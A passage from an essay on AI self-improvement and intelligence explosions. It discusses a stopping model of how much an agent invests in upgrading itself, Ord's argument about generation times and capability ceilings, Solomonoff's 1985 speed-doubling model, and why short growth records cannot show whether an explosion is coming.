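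The stopping model can reproduce this. Suppose self-improvement becomes a thousand times cheaper, so that a unit costs half a penny instead of £5. With a ceiling of 80 per cent and £100 at stake, the agent now buys 8.3 units instead of 1.4 and becomes much more intelligent, but its chance of success rises only from 75 per cent to just under 80. This result depends on the ceiling staying where it is, and Amodei himself expects intelligence to make it possible to get around many limits over time.

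AI now does much more of the work of building AI than when he wrote the footnote in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers at his company ship eight times as much code each quarter as they did on average in 2021–2025. Progress isn't necessarily eight times as fast, because writing code is only part of developing a model. If it was half the work, for example, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of only 1.8 times. The amount of code also doesn't measure its quality.

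Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the generation time of such a feedback loop, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to the better one it helps to build. He proves that capability can grow without limit in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If it can't fall below some minimum, capability stays finite at every date, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

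In a model that Solomonoff published in 1985, computers take two years to double in speed, and AI then takes over the research that makes them faster. Researchers running on computers twice as fast need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, so the speed would become infinite four years from the start. If no doubling could take less than a month, computers would be only 64 times as fast after those four years. Their speed would still double every month after that, or grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

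Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes the model capable, so Ord expects the gains from rewriting it to run out unless the rest of the system improves too.

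He describes a plausible course for an intelligence explosion. Growth begins at a steady exponential rate set by human researchers and accelerates as AI takes over their work. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth settles into a faster exponential rate, then levels off as capability approaches a ceiling.

That ceiling might be the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could lose an unfair game. But Ord lists several ceilings that might come sooner. The Sun supplies limited energy, and reaching other stars would be slow. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use computing power far less efficiently than some other design. Training data contain little about skills that people can't put into words. The process could also stall because of flaws in the AI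 that started it.

An agent might therefore stop improving while it still had a lot to gain. In the stopping model, this would happen if another unit of intelligence required enormous resources while the agent was still well below its ceiling. A plateau in an agent's intelligence therefore isn't evidence that more intelligence would be useless to it.

Explosive growth on some measure also does not show that an agent is achieving much more. Ord's example is the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. If that time grew to infinity, the share of tasks the system got right would only reach 100 per cent, possibly on a narrow set of tasks.

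He also warns that nobody can tell from a short record whether an explosion is coming. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, many people would expect it to run away towards infinity. But if the pattern continued, capability after $t$ months would be roughly proportional to $e^{0.05t^2}$, which grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. Weak early returns are just as hard to interpret, because later gains could make up for them. An agent deciding whether to keep upgrading itself can therefore treat its last few upgrades as some evidence about the next ones, but it can't tell from them how far the process will go.

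Self-improvement can be worthwhile without being explosive. Ord points out that if automation made AI research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.
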